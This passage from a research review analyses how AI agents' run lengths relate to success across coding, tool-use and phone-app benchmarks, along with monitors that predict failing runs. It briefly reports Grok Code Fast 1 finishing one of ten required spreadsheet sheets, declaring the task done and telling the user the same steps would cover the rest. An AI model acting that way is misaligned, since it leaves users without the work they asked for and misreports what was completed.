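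The need to search for tools probably explains much of the difference from the other benchmarks. Mo and colleagues attributed nearly half of the two Claude models' failures to searches that missed a suitable tool even though the agent had asked for the right thing. An agent can recover from such a miss by rewording the search. Longer runs on this benchmark often meant more exploration. On average, Sonnet searched about three times per task and used 2.7 different tools, while Gemini searched 1.4 times and used one.

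Claude Opus 4 took more steps (25.5) and used more tools (3.4) than Sonnet, but succeeded on fewer tasks (71%). Mo and colleagues take this as a sign of diminishing returns and perhaps accumulating errors. That is plausible, but the two models differ by only eight tasks out of 95, and Opus may have done worse for reasons unrelated to its extra tool use.

More recent models can also stop too early. *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,000 tasks with real MCP servers. A correct solution took 9.8 tool calls on average. An automated system assigned each failed run a main cause. Early stopping was the main cause of 43% of failures for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 41% for GPT-5.4 and 36% for Claude Opus 4.6, all strong models. Gemini passed 78.2% of the tasks, so it failed roughly 9% of all tasks mainly because it stopped too early.

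Early stopping was rare in two newer models, causing only 3.6% of GPT-5.5's failures and 3.8% of Claude Opus 4.7's. Yet Opus 4.7 passed 79.1% of the tasks, only slightly more than Gemini. A quarter of Opus 4.7's failures came from wrongly combining information it had already gathered. Opus 4.7 and Gemini thus had similar success rates but very different weaknesses, and only Gemini's makes runs too short.

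The shortest runs came from o3 Pro, a reasoning model that passed 44.5% of the tasks. In 40% of its failures, or more than a fifth of all tasks, it made no tool calls and so did no exploration, even though the tasks were designed to need outside information. Bandi and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the model's default behavior and the tasks.

### Fewer steps with better tools

In *OSWorld-MCP*, Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025) tested seven agents on 361 computer tasks, such as copying a spreadsheet column to a new sheet. At each step, the agent could use the mouse and keyboard or call one of a set of MCP tools. They report "no obvious correlation" between the average number of steps and what they call the tool invocation rate, the share of tasks on which the agent succeeded and also made the right choice about whether to use a tool.

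That finding covers more than success, and it pools results from different step limits and groups of tasks. When the seven agents had tools available and a limit of 50 steps, those with higher success rates always averaged fewer steps, and the correlation between the two measures was −0.99. The most successful agent, Agent-S2.5, completed 49.5% of the tasks and averaged 17.0 steps, while the least successful, Qwen2.5-VL, completed 14.8% and averaged 37.2.

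The results for OpenAI's o3 show why even such a strong correlation is poor evidence about planning. Without tools, o3 averaged 14.0 steps with a 15-step limit and 44.8 with a 50-step limit, while its success rate rose only from 8.3% to 12.8%. In both conditions, its average length mostly reflected the limit the researchers had set.

When o3 got access to the tools under the 50-step limit, its average fell from 44.8 steps to 32.1 and its success rate nearly doubled, to 25.2%. A single tool call can replace several clicks. Installing an extension in a code editor, for example, took at least four steps with the mouse and keyboard, but only one with the right tool. So runs can become shorter and more successful without any improvement in the model's ability to plan.

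### From averages to planning

The benchmarks give such different answers that no single rule connects a model's average length with its success rate. Apart from Feng and colleagues' figure, these correlations come from the published averages:

| Source | Agents | Measure of length | Correlation with score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AgentCompass* | 7 | steps | −0.76 to +0.68 |
| Feng and colleagues | 19 | actions | −0.67 |
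| Wu and colleagues | 20 | turns | +0.37 |
| Wang and colleagues | 20 | tool calls | −0.53 |
| Mo and colleagues | 12 | steps | +0.82 |
| Jia and colleagues | 7 | steps | −0.99 |

Simple arithmetic shows how both signs can arise even when the models solve tasks equally efficiently. If a model has success rate *s*, and its successful and failed runs have average lengths *L*ₛ and *L*_f, then its overall average length is *s* × *L*ₛ + (1 − *s*) × *L*_f.

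Suppose every model takes 10 steps when it succeeds, and gets stuck and runs to step 50 when it fails. A model that succeeds 20% of the time averages 42 steps, and one that succeeds 80% of the time averages 18. If models instead give up after 2 steps when they fail, the weaker model averages 3.6 steps and the stronger one 8.4. The correlation between success rate and average step count is perfectly negative in the first case and perfectly positive in the second, although successful runs take 10 steps in both.

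The real results partly fit this arithmetic. Agents that operate phone apps often loop until they reach the step limit, and their step counts correlate negatively with success rate. In Mo and colleagues' tests, the weaker models mostly made only a few calls, and the correlation is positive. But the arithmetic can't explain everything. In Jia and colleagues' tests with tools, Claude 4 Sonnet failed on 56.7% of the tasks under a 50-step limit. If all those runs had lasted 50 steps, they alone would have raised its average to 28 steps, but the average was 20.1, so many of its failed runs must have ended well before the limit.

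Abilities other than planning may also contribute to the link between step count and success rate. A model that already knows how a tool works makes fewer failed calls and succeeds more often. Wu and colleagues suspect that this familiarity explains some of their results. GPT-5 succeeded on 76% of the database tasks but only 48% of the GitHub tasks, and they suggest that models have more training data for services that developers can easily run on their own machines. If so, a model could have shorter, more successful runs in one environment than in another even if it plans equally well in both.

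The choice of scaffold also complicates comparisons because it can change which model scores higher. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 44% with the Mini-SWE-agent scaffold and 63% with OpenHands, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 72% and 62%. *AgentCompass* gives only one average step count per model for this benchmark. The correlation between those step counts and the scores is −0.76 with Mini-SWE-agent and −0.46 with OpenHands. Feng and colleagues ran the GPT, Claude and Gemini models with one common scaffold but gave most of the other models their own prompts and sets of actions.

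The samples are also very small. With seven models, a correlation of −0.76 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.96 to −0.02, so the true correlation could be very strong or almost absent. The interval for Feng and colleagues' 19 agents is narrower, from about −0.86 to −0.31. Both intervals assume that the models are independent, which is doubtful when several come from the same developer and share training methods.

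A relationship between step count and success rate across models may not hold within any of them. Suppose model A succeeds on 80% of its 10-step runs and 90% of its 20-step runs, while model B succeeds on 30% of its 30-step runs and 40% of its 40-step runs. If each model's runs are split evenly between its two lengths, model A averages 15 steps and 85% success, and model B averages 35 steps and 35% success. The model with the shorter average run has the higher success rate, even though longer runs succeed more often within each model.

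## Comparing one agent's successful and failed runs across tasks

Researchers usually find that an agent's failed runs are longer than its successful ones. This is the most common finding about trajectory length. Both groups come from the same agent, so differences between models can't explain the gap. But the groups contain different tasks, and successful and failed runs end in different ways, so either difference could contribute to the gap.

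### Software repair

In *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour*, Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues (2025) analysed the trajectories of three coding agents on SWE-bench Lite and SWE-bench Verified, two sets of real bug reports from open-source projects. They expected failed runs to be longer because a stuck agent goes down unproductive paths. Failed runs were longer for every agent on both benchmarks. The lengths below count each thought, action and result as a separate event, so a single step can add three.

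| Agent | Benchmark | Average success | Average failure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | Lite | 158 | 178 | +12.6% |
| SWE-agent | Verified | 152 | 180 | +18.5% |
| OpenHands | Lite | 61 | 80 | +31.0% |
| OpenHands | Verified | 54 | 99 | +82.5% |
| Prometheus | Lite | 87 | 136 | +56.6% |
| Prometheus | Verified | 147 | 221 | +50.7% |

The percentages exaggerate some of the differences between agents. On Lite, failed runs were longer than successful ones by 19 events for OpenHands and 20 for SWE-agent. SWE-agent's percentage is much lower only because its successful runs were 2.6 times as long as OpenHands's. Majgaonkar and colleagues suggest that working in many small steps may make failures less extreme, but three agents running on different models are weak evidence for that.

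Failures also varied more in length. For Prometheus on Lite, the standard deviation was 101 events for failures and 35 for successes. Majgaonkar and colleagues infer that some failures end fairly quickly while others run on unpredictably.

Many failed runs found the right file and then wrote the wrong fix, so a long failed run doesn't necessarily mean that the agent was looking in the wrong place. On Lite, 73% to 81% of each agent's failed runs changed every file that the reference fix changed. On Verified, 59% to 67% did.

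### Scientific software, web research and phone apps

The same gap appears in a very different kind of task. In *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026), an agent sees example inputs and outputs from a scientific program and has to write a program that matches its behavior on unseen inputs. Qwen3.8-Max attempted 3,000 such tasks once each and solved 22.8%. Its successful runs took a median of 58 turns, while the failures that Li and colleagues attribute to the model took a median of 85. They describe this as an association and don't claim that long runs cause failure.

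Wang, Pneg and Wang (2026), in *Adaptive Consistency Graph for Long-Horizon Agents*, calculated success rates for runs grouped by length. One of their agents combined the model DeepSeek-v4-flash with ReAct, a simple scaffold in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting, and had a nominal budget of 100 actions per task. On BrowseComp-Plus, where agents answer research questions from a fixed collection of documents, it succeeded in 279 of the 287 runs that took 1 to 20 actions (97.2%), but in only 24 of the 170 that took 61 to 100 (14.1%). On SWE-bench Lite, its success rate fell from 84.8% to 34.7% between the same two ranges.

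The decline isn't universal. On DeepPlanning, a set of shopping and travel tasks with many constraints, short runs often failed too. This agent solved only 6.4% of those tasks, so its success rate had little room to fall as runs got longer.

Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *MobileGym*, tested nine models on 256 tasks in simulated phone apps. The average length of failed runs can be calculated from the reported success rates and the average lengths of all runs and of successful runs. Every model's failed runs were longer on average than its successful ones, with averages across models of about 19 to 35 steps for failures and 8 to 14 for successes.

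### From short successes to good planning

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that AgentFounder, Alibaba's web-research agent, was generally more accurate in runs with fewer tool calls. They trained it with continual pre-training, an extra round of training on agent-like text before the usual fine-tuning, then ran it three times on the tasks in four benchmarks. Runs with more than 40 calls averaged only 17.5% accuracy. In their interpretation, the model's success in short runs "suggests improved planning capabilities, allowing more efficient task completion".

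The data don't establish that the extra training improved planning, because all the runs in the analysis come from AgentFounder, with no weaker planner for comparison. To show an improvement, Su and colleagues would at least have needed the same analysis of the model without the extra training, on the same tasks.

They also explain the two ends of the scale differently. They attribute the high accuracy of short runs to planning, but they attribute the low accuracy of runs with more than 40 calls to the tasks, calling these runs "more challenging cases". If long runs come from hard tasks, short runs presumably come from easy ones, which an agent can complete without good planning.

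AgentFounder used tools heavily on open-ended research and sparingly on well-defined questions. On BrowseComp-en, which requires persistent browsing, many of its runs made a large number of tool calls, and it answered 39.9% of the questions correctly. On the text questions of GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, its runs made fewer calls, and it answered 72.8% correctly. Combining runs from both benchmarks would make short runs look more accurate even if the agent planned equally well on each.

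The shortest runs don't fit the inference either. When AgentFounder made no tool calls, its accuracy dropped from 81.3% to 66.7%. The size of the drop is uncertain because there were very few such runs, but an agent that answers straight away shows no sign of planning its research.

Poor planning can lengthen a failed run. One of the bugs in Majgaonkar and colleagues' study made the mathematics library SymPy give a wrong answer when dividing polynomials. OpenHands and Prometheus both reproduced the bug but misdiagnosed it. Their fixes caused new errors, which they tried to patch with more code, and Prometheus repeated this cycle several times without reconsidering its diagnosis. Cases like this probably account for some of the average gap in length between successful and failed runs, but the gap could also arise without them in at least two ways.

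### Hard tasks take longer and fail more often

Suppose an agent attempts 100 easy tasks and 100 hard ones. Every run takes 10 steps on an easy task and 40 on a hard one, whether or not it succeeds.

| Tasks | Steps per run | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10 | 90 | 10 |
| Hard | 40 | 30 | 70 |

The successful runs average 17.5 steps and the failed runs about 36, even though failures are no longer than successes on either kind of task. The difference arises because hard tasks make up most of the failures and few of the successes. Grouping the runs by length would show a 90% success rate for short runs and 30% for long ones, a decline much like the one on BrowseComp-Plus.

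Li and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Across the 46 families of scientific software that their tasks come from, families with lower success rates had longer median runs (correlation −0.647). The medians presumably include failed runs, which weakens this evidence, because a family with more failures would then have a longer median run even if its tasks needed no more work.

In *MobileGym*, Wu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, in their simulator, which raised its success rate on the test tasks from 9.4% to 22.2%. They then paired simulator runs with real-phone runs that had the same task and outcome. For tasks that required changing something on the phone, such as turning on an alarm, the model's successful simulator runs in these pairs averaged 5.0 steps before training and 10.1 after, most likely because the trained model could also finish tasks that take more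 steps. Someone who took longer successful runs as a sign of worse planning would wrongly conclude that training had made the model worse.

The obvious remedy is to compare runs on the same task, where the link between length and failure can reverse (see the next section).

### Stopping rules set the length of failures

A successful run normally ends when the work is done, while a failed run goes on until the agent gives up, delivers a wrong result or reaches a limit.

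A limit on run length can make an agent's failures longer than its successes even when it behaves the same way in both. The forgetful searcher from the folder example has a 1 in 8 chance of finding the file at every look, so only luck separates its successes from its failures. If someone stops it after 20 looks, it succeeds in 93% of its runs. Those successes average 6.5 looks and every failure takes 20, about three times as long. With a limit of 40, the successes average 7.8 looks and every failure takes 40, about five times as long.

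The *MobileGym* comparison between the simulator and the phone shows a similar effect in a real agent. Each task had a limit of 15 to 60 steps, with extra steps in the simulator for tasks that required filling in an answer form. The simulator also had loop detection, which ended a run once the agent had repeated the same action ten times in a row. The phone had no loop detection, so a stuck agent could go on until it reached the limit. For the untrained model, on tasks that required changing something, the paired runs had these average lengths:

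| Outcome | Simulator | Real phone |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 5.0 steps | 6.0 steps |
| Failure | 16.7 steps | 38.3 steps |

Successes were about equally long in both settings, but failures were more than twice as long on the phone as in the simulator. Failures took 3.3 times as many steps as successes in the simulator and 6.4 times as many on the phone, so the ratio a researcher reported would depend on which setting they used. Wu and colleagues therefore treat the lengths of failed runs as information about how the runs ended, not as evidence about the agent's trajectories.

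One example is a phone task that required publishing a post in a Reddit community where every post needed a tag. The untrained model clicked the greyed-out "Post" button at step 10 and kept clicking it, with identical reasoning each time, until it reached the limit at step 60. After training, the model clicked the button twice, then added the missing tag and published the post in 22 steps. The simulator's loop detection would have ended the failed run at step 19, making it shorter than the successful one.

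The phone and the simulator differed in their apps and data as well as in loop detection. The trained model's failures were shorter on the phone (17.4 steps) than in the simulator (23.8), although there were only 12 pairs. That model may have got stuck in loops less often, in which case the missing loop detection would have mattered less.

Step limits can also shorten failures. Li and colleagues limited each of their 3,000 runs to 100 turns and one hour, which cut off any failing agent that would have continued longer. On a subset of 100 tasks, they allowed up to 500 turns and three hours, and Qwen3.8-Max took a median of 356.5 turns. It failed 97 of these tasks, so that median mostly describes failures. The subset may be harder than average, but a median that high was impossible under the 100-turn limit. GLM-5.3 also solved only three of the 100 tasks, but its median was 69.5 turns, about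 a fifth of Qwen3.8-Max's.

OpenHands' results on software repair probably reflect a limit too. On both benchmarks, its longest success and its longest failure had between 295 and 297 events, which would fit a limit of about 100 cycles. Prometheus often failed because it reached a recursion limit, a cap on how many times a process may call itself. The size of the gap for both agents therefore depends partly on how these limits were set.

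The scaffold can change how runs end even when the model and tasks stay the same. On BrowseComp-Plus, only 3.8% of DeepSeek-v4-flash's failures with ReAct came from running out of budget, compared with 95.3% with ACON, a scaffold that compresses the agent's history. A stopping rule can also remove the usual pattern. AgentProcessBench, a collection of runs with labelled steps, reports this for BFCL, a function-calling benchmark where a run ends at the first reply without a tool call.

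But limits can't explain the BrowseComp-Plus result for ReAct, because so few of its failures reached one. In 96.2% of them, the agent gave a wrong answer. None of the failures contained an exact repetition, which Wang and colleagues define as the same call, or the same short sequence of calls, twice in a row. The remaining explanations are harder questions, less obvious kinds of unproductive searching, or both. Wang and colleagues caution that length reflects both the difficulty of the task and the agent's behaviour.

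### Estimating costs and raising alarms

The difference in length between successful and failed runs helps estimate how much work failures add, whatever the reason failed runs are long. On SWE-bench Verified, Majgaonkar and colleagues analysed 265 successful and 228 failed runs by OpenHands. Failures made up 46% of the runs but about 61% of the events. The average successful run had 54 events, but counting failed runs, OpenHands used about 139 events for every bug it fixed. A developer who looked only at successful runs would underestimate the work per fix by more than half. An estimate of work per fix only holds for similar tasks and the same stopping rules, and the cost in money could be out of proportion to the number of events because later steps usually process more text.

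Majgaonkar and colleagues also propose using this gap to monitor runs, so that a developer could stop those that seem likely to fail. But the lengths of successes and failures overlap heavily. For SWE-agent on Verified, failures averaged 28 events longer than successes, about half the standard deviation within each group. If the lengths were normally distributed, a randomly chosen failure would be longer than a randomly chosen success only about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Actual run lengths are more skewed, so 64% is a rough estimate.

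Wang and colleagues' counts show what a simple alarm would do. Suppose a developer stops the ReAct agent with DeepSeek-v4-flash whenever it goes past 60 actions:

| Benchmark | Failures cut short | Successes lost |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | 55% | 4% |
| SWE-bench Lite | 49% | 20% |

On BrowseComp-Plus this might be a good tradeoff. On SWE-bench Lite, the same rule would stop one in five of the same agent's successful runs before they finished. A developer would therefore have to set the threshold separately for each kind of task, using past runs whose outcomes are known. On both benchmarks, about half of the failed runs would end before reaching the threshold, and the rest would already have used 60 of their 100 actions when they reached it.

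An alarm based on the agent's actions can trigger sooner. MobileGym's loop detection would have prevented 41 pointless clicks on the "Post" button, and it wouldn't have stopped the trained model's successful run, which was three steps longer. But it detects only exact repetition, so it would have missed all of the ReAct agent's failures on BrowseComp-Plus.

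## Comparing different agents' runs, and repeated runs, on the same task

Comparing runs on the same task removes the biggest problem with comparing successes and failures across tasks, which is that the work differs. When different agents attempt the same software repair, successful runs tend to be slightly longer than failed ones, although each agent's own failures are longer than its successes. Comparing repeated runs by a single agent on one task is a stricter test, and the link between length and success looks weak in those runs.

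### Nineteen agents on 500 repair tasks

Mehtiyev and Assunção analysed 9,374 runs by 19 agents built from eight scaffolds and 14 models. Apart from a few missing runs, each agent had attempted each of the 500 software-repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified once, so they could compare successful and failed runs by the same agent across tasks, and by different agents on the same task.

For each of the 19 agents, failed runs were longer than successful ones. The difference ranged from 14.0% for OpenHands with GPT-5 to 111.9% for SWE-agent with the open model LM-32B. Majgaonkar and colleagues found a similar range, 12.6% to 82.5%, for SWE-agent and OpenHands.

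To compare runs within tasks, Mehtiyev and Assunção used the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others failed. For each task, they calculated the average length of the successful runs and of the failed runs. Across tasks, these averages had a mean of 44.0 steps for successful runs and 39.6 for failed runs. Successful runs were longer on 263 tasks (63%), a share that chance alone would almost never produce, but the mean difference was only 4.4 steps.

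Task difficulty explains much of the disagreement between the two results, since all 19 agents took more steps on tasks that fewer agents solved.

The two comparisons also cover different tasks. On 55 of the 500 tasks, every agent failed, so runs on those tasks count as failures in the comparison within agents and are left out of the comparison within tasks. Those runs used 12.4% of all the computation. Twelve of the 55 tasks needed only a small change to one file, and the best agents found the right file every time but usually changed the wrong part of the program. On one task, the best agent took 61 steps and edited four files that control how a figure appears on screen, but the reference fix was three lines in the code that saves the figure.

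### How the comparison reverses

Suppose a careful agent and a hasty agent each attempt an easy task and a hard task 100 times. The careful agent takes more steps and succeeds more often on both.

| Agent and task | Steps in every run | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful agent, easy task | 20 | 90 | 10 |
| Careful agent, hard task | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| Hasty agent, easy task | 16 | 70 | 30 |
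| Hasty agent, hard task | 50 | 20 | 80 |

The same 400 runs give these averages:

| Runs compared | Average success | Average failure |
|---|---|---|
| Careful agent, both tasks | 34.3 steps | 53.3 steps |
| Hasty agent, both tasks | 23.6 steps | 40.7 steps |
| Easy task, both agents | 18.3 steps | 17.0 steps |
| Hard task, both agents | 57.1 steps | 53.8 steps |

Each agent's failures are longer than its successes because most of the failures come from the hard task. The pattern reverses within each task, because most of the successes there come from the careful agent, which takes more steps. Neither comparison shows whether taking more steps helps. When the same agent repeats the same task, its successes and failures have exactly the same length.

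The result for each task would reverse if the two agents swapped step counts. If the more successful agent took 16 steps on the easy task and 50 on the hard one, and the less successful agent took 20 and 60, successes would average 17.8 steps on the easy task and failures 19.0. On the hard task, successes would average 52.9 steps and failures 56.2. So the real figures of 44.0 for successes and 39.6 for failures may differ only because the more successful of these 19 agents tended to take more steps. The same comparison might well give the opposite result on the phone benchmark where weaker agents often got stuck until the step limit.

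Comparing different agents on one task doesn't control for any of the differences between them, as Mehtiyev and Assunção acknowledge. The 19 agents differ in their models, instructions and tools, and their developers ran them at different times. Chance also affects the results because each agent attempted each task only once. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs on the same benchmark and found that an agent's success rate, estimated from one run per task, varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. Chance may therefore partly explain which agents succeeded and which failed on some of the 416 tasks.

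### Reading, editing and verifying

Since length gave such an ambiguous result, Mehtiyev and Assunção also looked at what the agents did with their steps. Three habits correlated with success rate across the 19 agents:

| Habit | Correlation with success rate |
|---|---|
| Waiting longer before the first edit | +0.68 |
| Spending more of the first ten steps on edits | −0.78 |
| Spending a larger share of all steps on verification | +0.50 |

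Two agents each took 32 steps on the same bug in Astropy, a library for astronomers, but only CodeSweep, running Kimi K2, solved the task. It browsed the code first, then went through a series of edits and failed checks before its tests passed. SWE-agent, running GPT-4, made an edit on its first step and never got out of a cycle of edits and runtime errors. Both runs contain many failed attempts, so someone who saw only the middle of each might have trouble telling which agent would succeed.

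More verification may help explain why successful runs are longer on the same task. Among six agents that Mehtiyev and Assunção examined more closely, the strong ones spent 35–37% of their steps on verification and the weak ones 12–19%. As a rough illustration, 36% of a 44-step run is about 16 verification steps, and 16% of a 39.6-step run is about 6. That difference of about 10 steps would more than cover the 4.4-step gap in length.

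Verification isn't essential for every agent, though. Trae, running Doubao-Seed-Code, solved 78.5% of the tasks while spending only 0.1% of its steps on verification. The correlation of +0.50 is imprecise because it comes from only 19 agents, and the true value could be anywhere from just above zero to about 0.8.

It's also unclear whether these habits cause success. The six agents kept to the same habits whether the fix was small or large. SWE-agent with Claude 3 Opus started editing immediately on every task, while OpenHands with Claude 4 Sonnet waited until about the tenth step. An agent rarely read first on some tasks and edited first on others, so we can't separate the effect of reading first from everything else that makes Claude 4 Sonnet better than Claude 3 Opus.

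Success depends heavily on the model. SWE-agent's success rate ranged from 15.1% to 66.6% across six models, whereas Claude 4 Sonnet's differed by only 3.8 points between SWE-agent and OpenHands. Newer models may both read more before editing and write better fixes.

Mehtiyev and Assunção suggest that a monitor could use early edits to flag runs that are likely to fail. But if an agent's habits hardly vary from run to run, the monitor would mostly identify the agent. It would flag almost every run of SWE-agent with Claude 3 Opus, including the ones that succeed, so it would be of little use to a developer who uses only that agent.

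### Repeated attempts on Toolathlon

Repeated runs by one model on one task avoid this problem. *The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) includes such runs on Toolathlon, the benchmark it introduced. Its 108 tasks use 32 applications and 604 tools. In one task, the agent has to download students' programs from email, run them and enter the grades in a course website. Each model attempted every task three times, with a limit of 100 turns, and a script checked the final state of the applications.

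The models were often inconsistent from one attempt to the next. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which had the highest average success rate (38.6%), solved 51.9% of the tasks at least once but only 20.4% on all three attempts.

Models' average trajectory length has no clear relationship with their success rate here either. Across the 17 models in the published results, the correlation between average turns and success rate is about +0.15, but it drops to about −0.23 without Gemini 2.5 Flash, which averaged only 8.3 turns and succeeded on 3.7% of tasks.

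A long run can also stop too early. One task was to make a spreadsheet of the most durable pop hits of the 1940s, with a sheet for each year. Grok Code Fast 1 worked for 66 turns, completed only the sheet for 1940 and declared the task finished. It told the user that the same steps would work for the other nine years.

Li and colleagues also examined two kinds of tool error, calls to tools that don't exist and calls that fail when the tool runs. The best models made few calls to nonexistent tools. Calls that failed when the tool ran were common to all models, and their frequency had no significant correlation with success rate across models. They suggest that error messages may even help, because the agent can learn from them how a tool works.

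For most models, however, runs with tool errors succeeded less often than runs without them, and the difference was largest for GPT-5. Task difficulty could explain this too. A hard task may require more calls to less familiar tools, which creates more chances for an error, and the agent may be more likely to fail it anyway. We would need to compare the same model's runs with and without errors on the same task to find out whether the errors themselves cause failures.

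### Successes and failures by the same model

Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, used the repeated runs on Toolathlon to compare each model with itself on the same task. The data covered 22 models and 2,286 model–task pairs with three runs each. The model always failed in 65.0% of the pairs, always succeeded in 12.5%, and had mixed outcomes in the other 22.5% (515 pairs). *ScienceIDE* (2026), which tests agents on scientific code, also reports mixed outcomes, in 28.0% of pairs over three attempts.

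Lee's main question was whether successful runs use more typical tools than failed runs. For each task, the usual set contains every tool that appears in more than half of the successful runs. Lee left out runs by models from the same family as the one under test, so that a model's own runs could not affect the set it was compared with. A run's closeness to the usual set is the number of tools they share, divided by the number of distinct tools in the two combined. If the usual set has four tools and a run uses three of them plus two others, the run scores 3/6, or 0.5.

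Successful runs scored 0.060 higher on average than failed runs by the same model on the same task, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.043 to 0.077. This difference is small compared with the example, where using one fewer unusual tool would raise the score from 0.5 to 0.6. Lee estimates that a gap of 0.060 corresponds to a chance of success 5.3 percentage points higher. The successful run was closer to the usual set in 59.8% of the pairs.

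Longer runs tend to use more tools, so a difference in length could have created this gap. When Lee adjusted for the number of turns, the gap shrank only slightly, to 0.053. The choice of tools therefore carries information beyond the number of turns. Lee used length only as a control, so this result doesn't directly show whether longer runs succeed more or less often.

Lee also found that agents called the same tool again after about 47% of errors, whether or not the run eventually succeeded. Lee suggests that this is a fixed habit with little bearing on the outcome. This is a reason not to treat the number of repeated calls as a sign of failure. However, the rate includes both calls with corrected input and calls with the same input. An agent that adds a missing booking reference and an agent that resends the faulty request could have the same rate, so successful and failed runs could still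 differ in how often they repeat a mistake unchanged.

### Gradual drift or an early mistake

The gap in tool use appears late in a run. Lee found no statistically clear difference between successes and failures at 10%, 25% or 50% of the way through. The gap was 0.015 at 75% and 0.039 at the end, in a slightly smaller sample. Lee concludes that agents gradually drift away from the usual tools and that no single early mistake decides the outcome. An unusual tool call made the next call 22.7 percentage points more likely to be unusual too, which supports this conclusion.

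In one of Lee's examples, the model GLM-4.6 had to create a milestone on GitHub from a structured data source. Its successful run took six steps. A failed run made the same first five choices but then fetched a web page in the wrong format, made 32 more unusual calls, and never wrote the required file.

The example also suggests a less interesting explanation for the gap. The usual tool set for this task has three tools: one that fetches data, one that writes a file and one that declares the task finished. A run that never writes the file must fail, and it also gets a low score for tool use. The low score is then partly another description of the failure, not its cause. The tool that declares the task finished creates a similar problem, because a run that hits the turn limit cannot have used it. (Agents on Toolathlon can also finish with an ordinary reply, so some completed runs lack it too.)

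These final tools could also help explain why the gap appears so late. Agents normally write files and declare tasks finished near the end, so the absence of those calls can't distinguish successful runs from failed ones halfway through. Unusual calls may follow one another simply because an agent repeats the same kind of step. An agent that opens ten web pages with an unusual tool makes ten unusual calls in a row, even if the first didn't cause the second.

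Tool names also don't show what the agent has understood, since it may open the right file with the usual tool and misread it. Bjarnason and colleagues compared the text of repeated coding runs and found that they often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, after which small differences grew into different strategies. Two runs can therefore take different directions well before their lists of tools differ.

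Lee interprets the link between tool use and success as causal. Lee argues that repeated runs differ only by chance, since the model and the task are the same, and that the random draws behind a run don't depend on whether it will succeed. As evidence, Lee shows that the first tool call didn't predict the outcome. When a model's three runs started with different tools, the runs with the less common first tool succeeded 51.3% of the time.

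But random draws don't make tool use a controlled treatment, because the same draws also affect how the agent reads the instructions and what inputs it gives to its tools. A good early reading of the task could lead both to the usual tools and to success. Some Toolathlon tasks use remote services or live information, so an outage could both make a run fail and push it towards unusual tools. Lee acknowledges that an unmeasured difference between runs could cause both unusual tool use and failure, and proposes an experiment that would steer some runs back towards the usual tools.

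In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that explanations based on an agent's history generally need to be tested by freezing a run partway through, changing only the history that the agent sees and letting it continue.

### What restarting a run would gain

Lee estimates that developers could raise success rates by restarting runs with unusual tool use. A monitor would check each run when it was 75% complete and restart the third whose tool use was least typical. The success rate of that third would rise from 44.9% to 53.7%. Lee didn't restart any runs, so the estimate comes from a statistical model, and it assumes that restarted runs would use tools as typically as successful runs do.

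Part of the estimated gain might not require a monitor. Of the mixed pairs, 267 had one success in three runs and 248 had two, so a randomly chosen run from them succeeds about 49% of the time. Replacing the flagged runs with random ones from the same pairs would provide about half of the gain. A developer also wouldn't know which tasks had mixed outcomes, and restarting a run doesn't help on a task that the model always fails.

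Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, studied 47 failed runs by one coding agent on repair tasks that it solved in two to six of eight attempts. They rebuilt the state of the code at many points in each run, let the agent continue repeatedly from each point, and measured how often it succeeded. This showed where the agent's chances of success had fallen.

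The results partly support the idea of gradual failure. In 30 of the 47 runs, no single drop accounted for half of the loss. But the largest drop usually came early, at a median of 28% of the way through the run, and in 35 runs it came no later than the first edit. About 81% of these largest drops occurred at reading steps, only slightly more than the 75% of all steps that were reading steps. The agent typically formed a wrong idea of the bug during a step that looked normal. The location of the largest drop is approximate, because several small drops in one run can be hard to rank.

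For 30 of the failed runs, Shen and colleagues identified a point where restarting looked better than continuing. They restarted the agent from scratch eight times for each, with only the steps left in the original budget. These 240 runs succeeded 39% of the time, compared with 26% when the agent continued from the same points. The average restart point was step 7, far earlier than Lee's 75% mark.

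A developer couldn't use this method to monitor runs live, because measuring one failed run took an average of 331 continuations. Restarting every run at a fixed point takes little compute but can do harm. Shen and colleagues calculated that restarting at step 10 would lower expected success by 7 points, because it would also discard runs that were going well.

A useful monitor would therefore have to recognise a failing run from its first steps. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) tests how well monitors can do this when the model and task stay the same. The study, co-authored by Assunção, extends the earlier work on difficulty. It measures how often a monitor gives a failed run a higher risk score than a successful one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

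The simplest example uses two Django bugs. An agent fixed the first in nine out of ten runs and the second in one out of ten. Across all 20 runs, a monitor that uses only these success rates ranks failures as riskier than successes in 90% of comparisons, counting ties as half. For either bug alone, it scores 50%, because it assigns every run the same risk.

Real monitors showed a similar gap. On about 80,000 runs by SWE-agent, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained monitors on features such as message length, errors, repetition and tool variety:

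| Turns observed | All runs together | Same model and task |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 69% | 54% |
| 20 | 75% | 65% |

In another 67,074 OpenHands runs, the score for runs of the same model on the same task stayed between 49% and 50% from the second turn to the twentieth. In a simulation based on a third set of runs, stopping runs early was worthwhile only with a score of roughly 84–93%. Early in a run, such monitors therefore mostly detect how difficult the task is. That can help a developer decide which tasks to attempt, but not whether to stop a particular run.

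Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also point out that a monitor can't calculate what percentage of a run is complete until the run ends. Lee's check at 75% would have to happen after a fixed number of turns instead, and might work less well.

### Whether more expensive runs succeed more often

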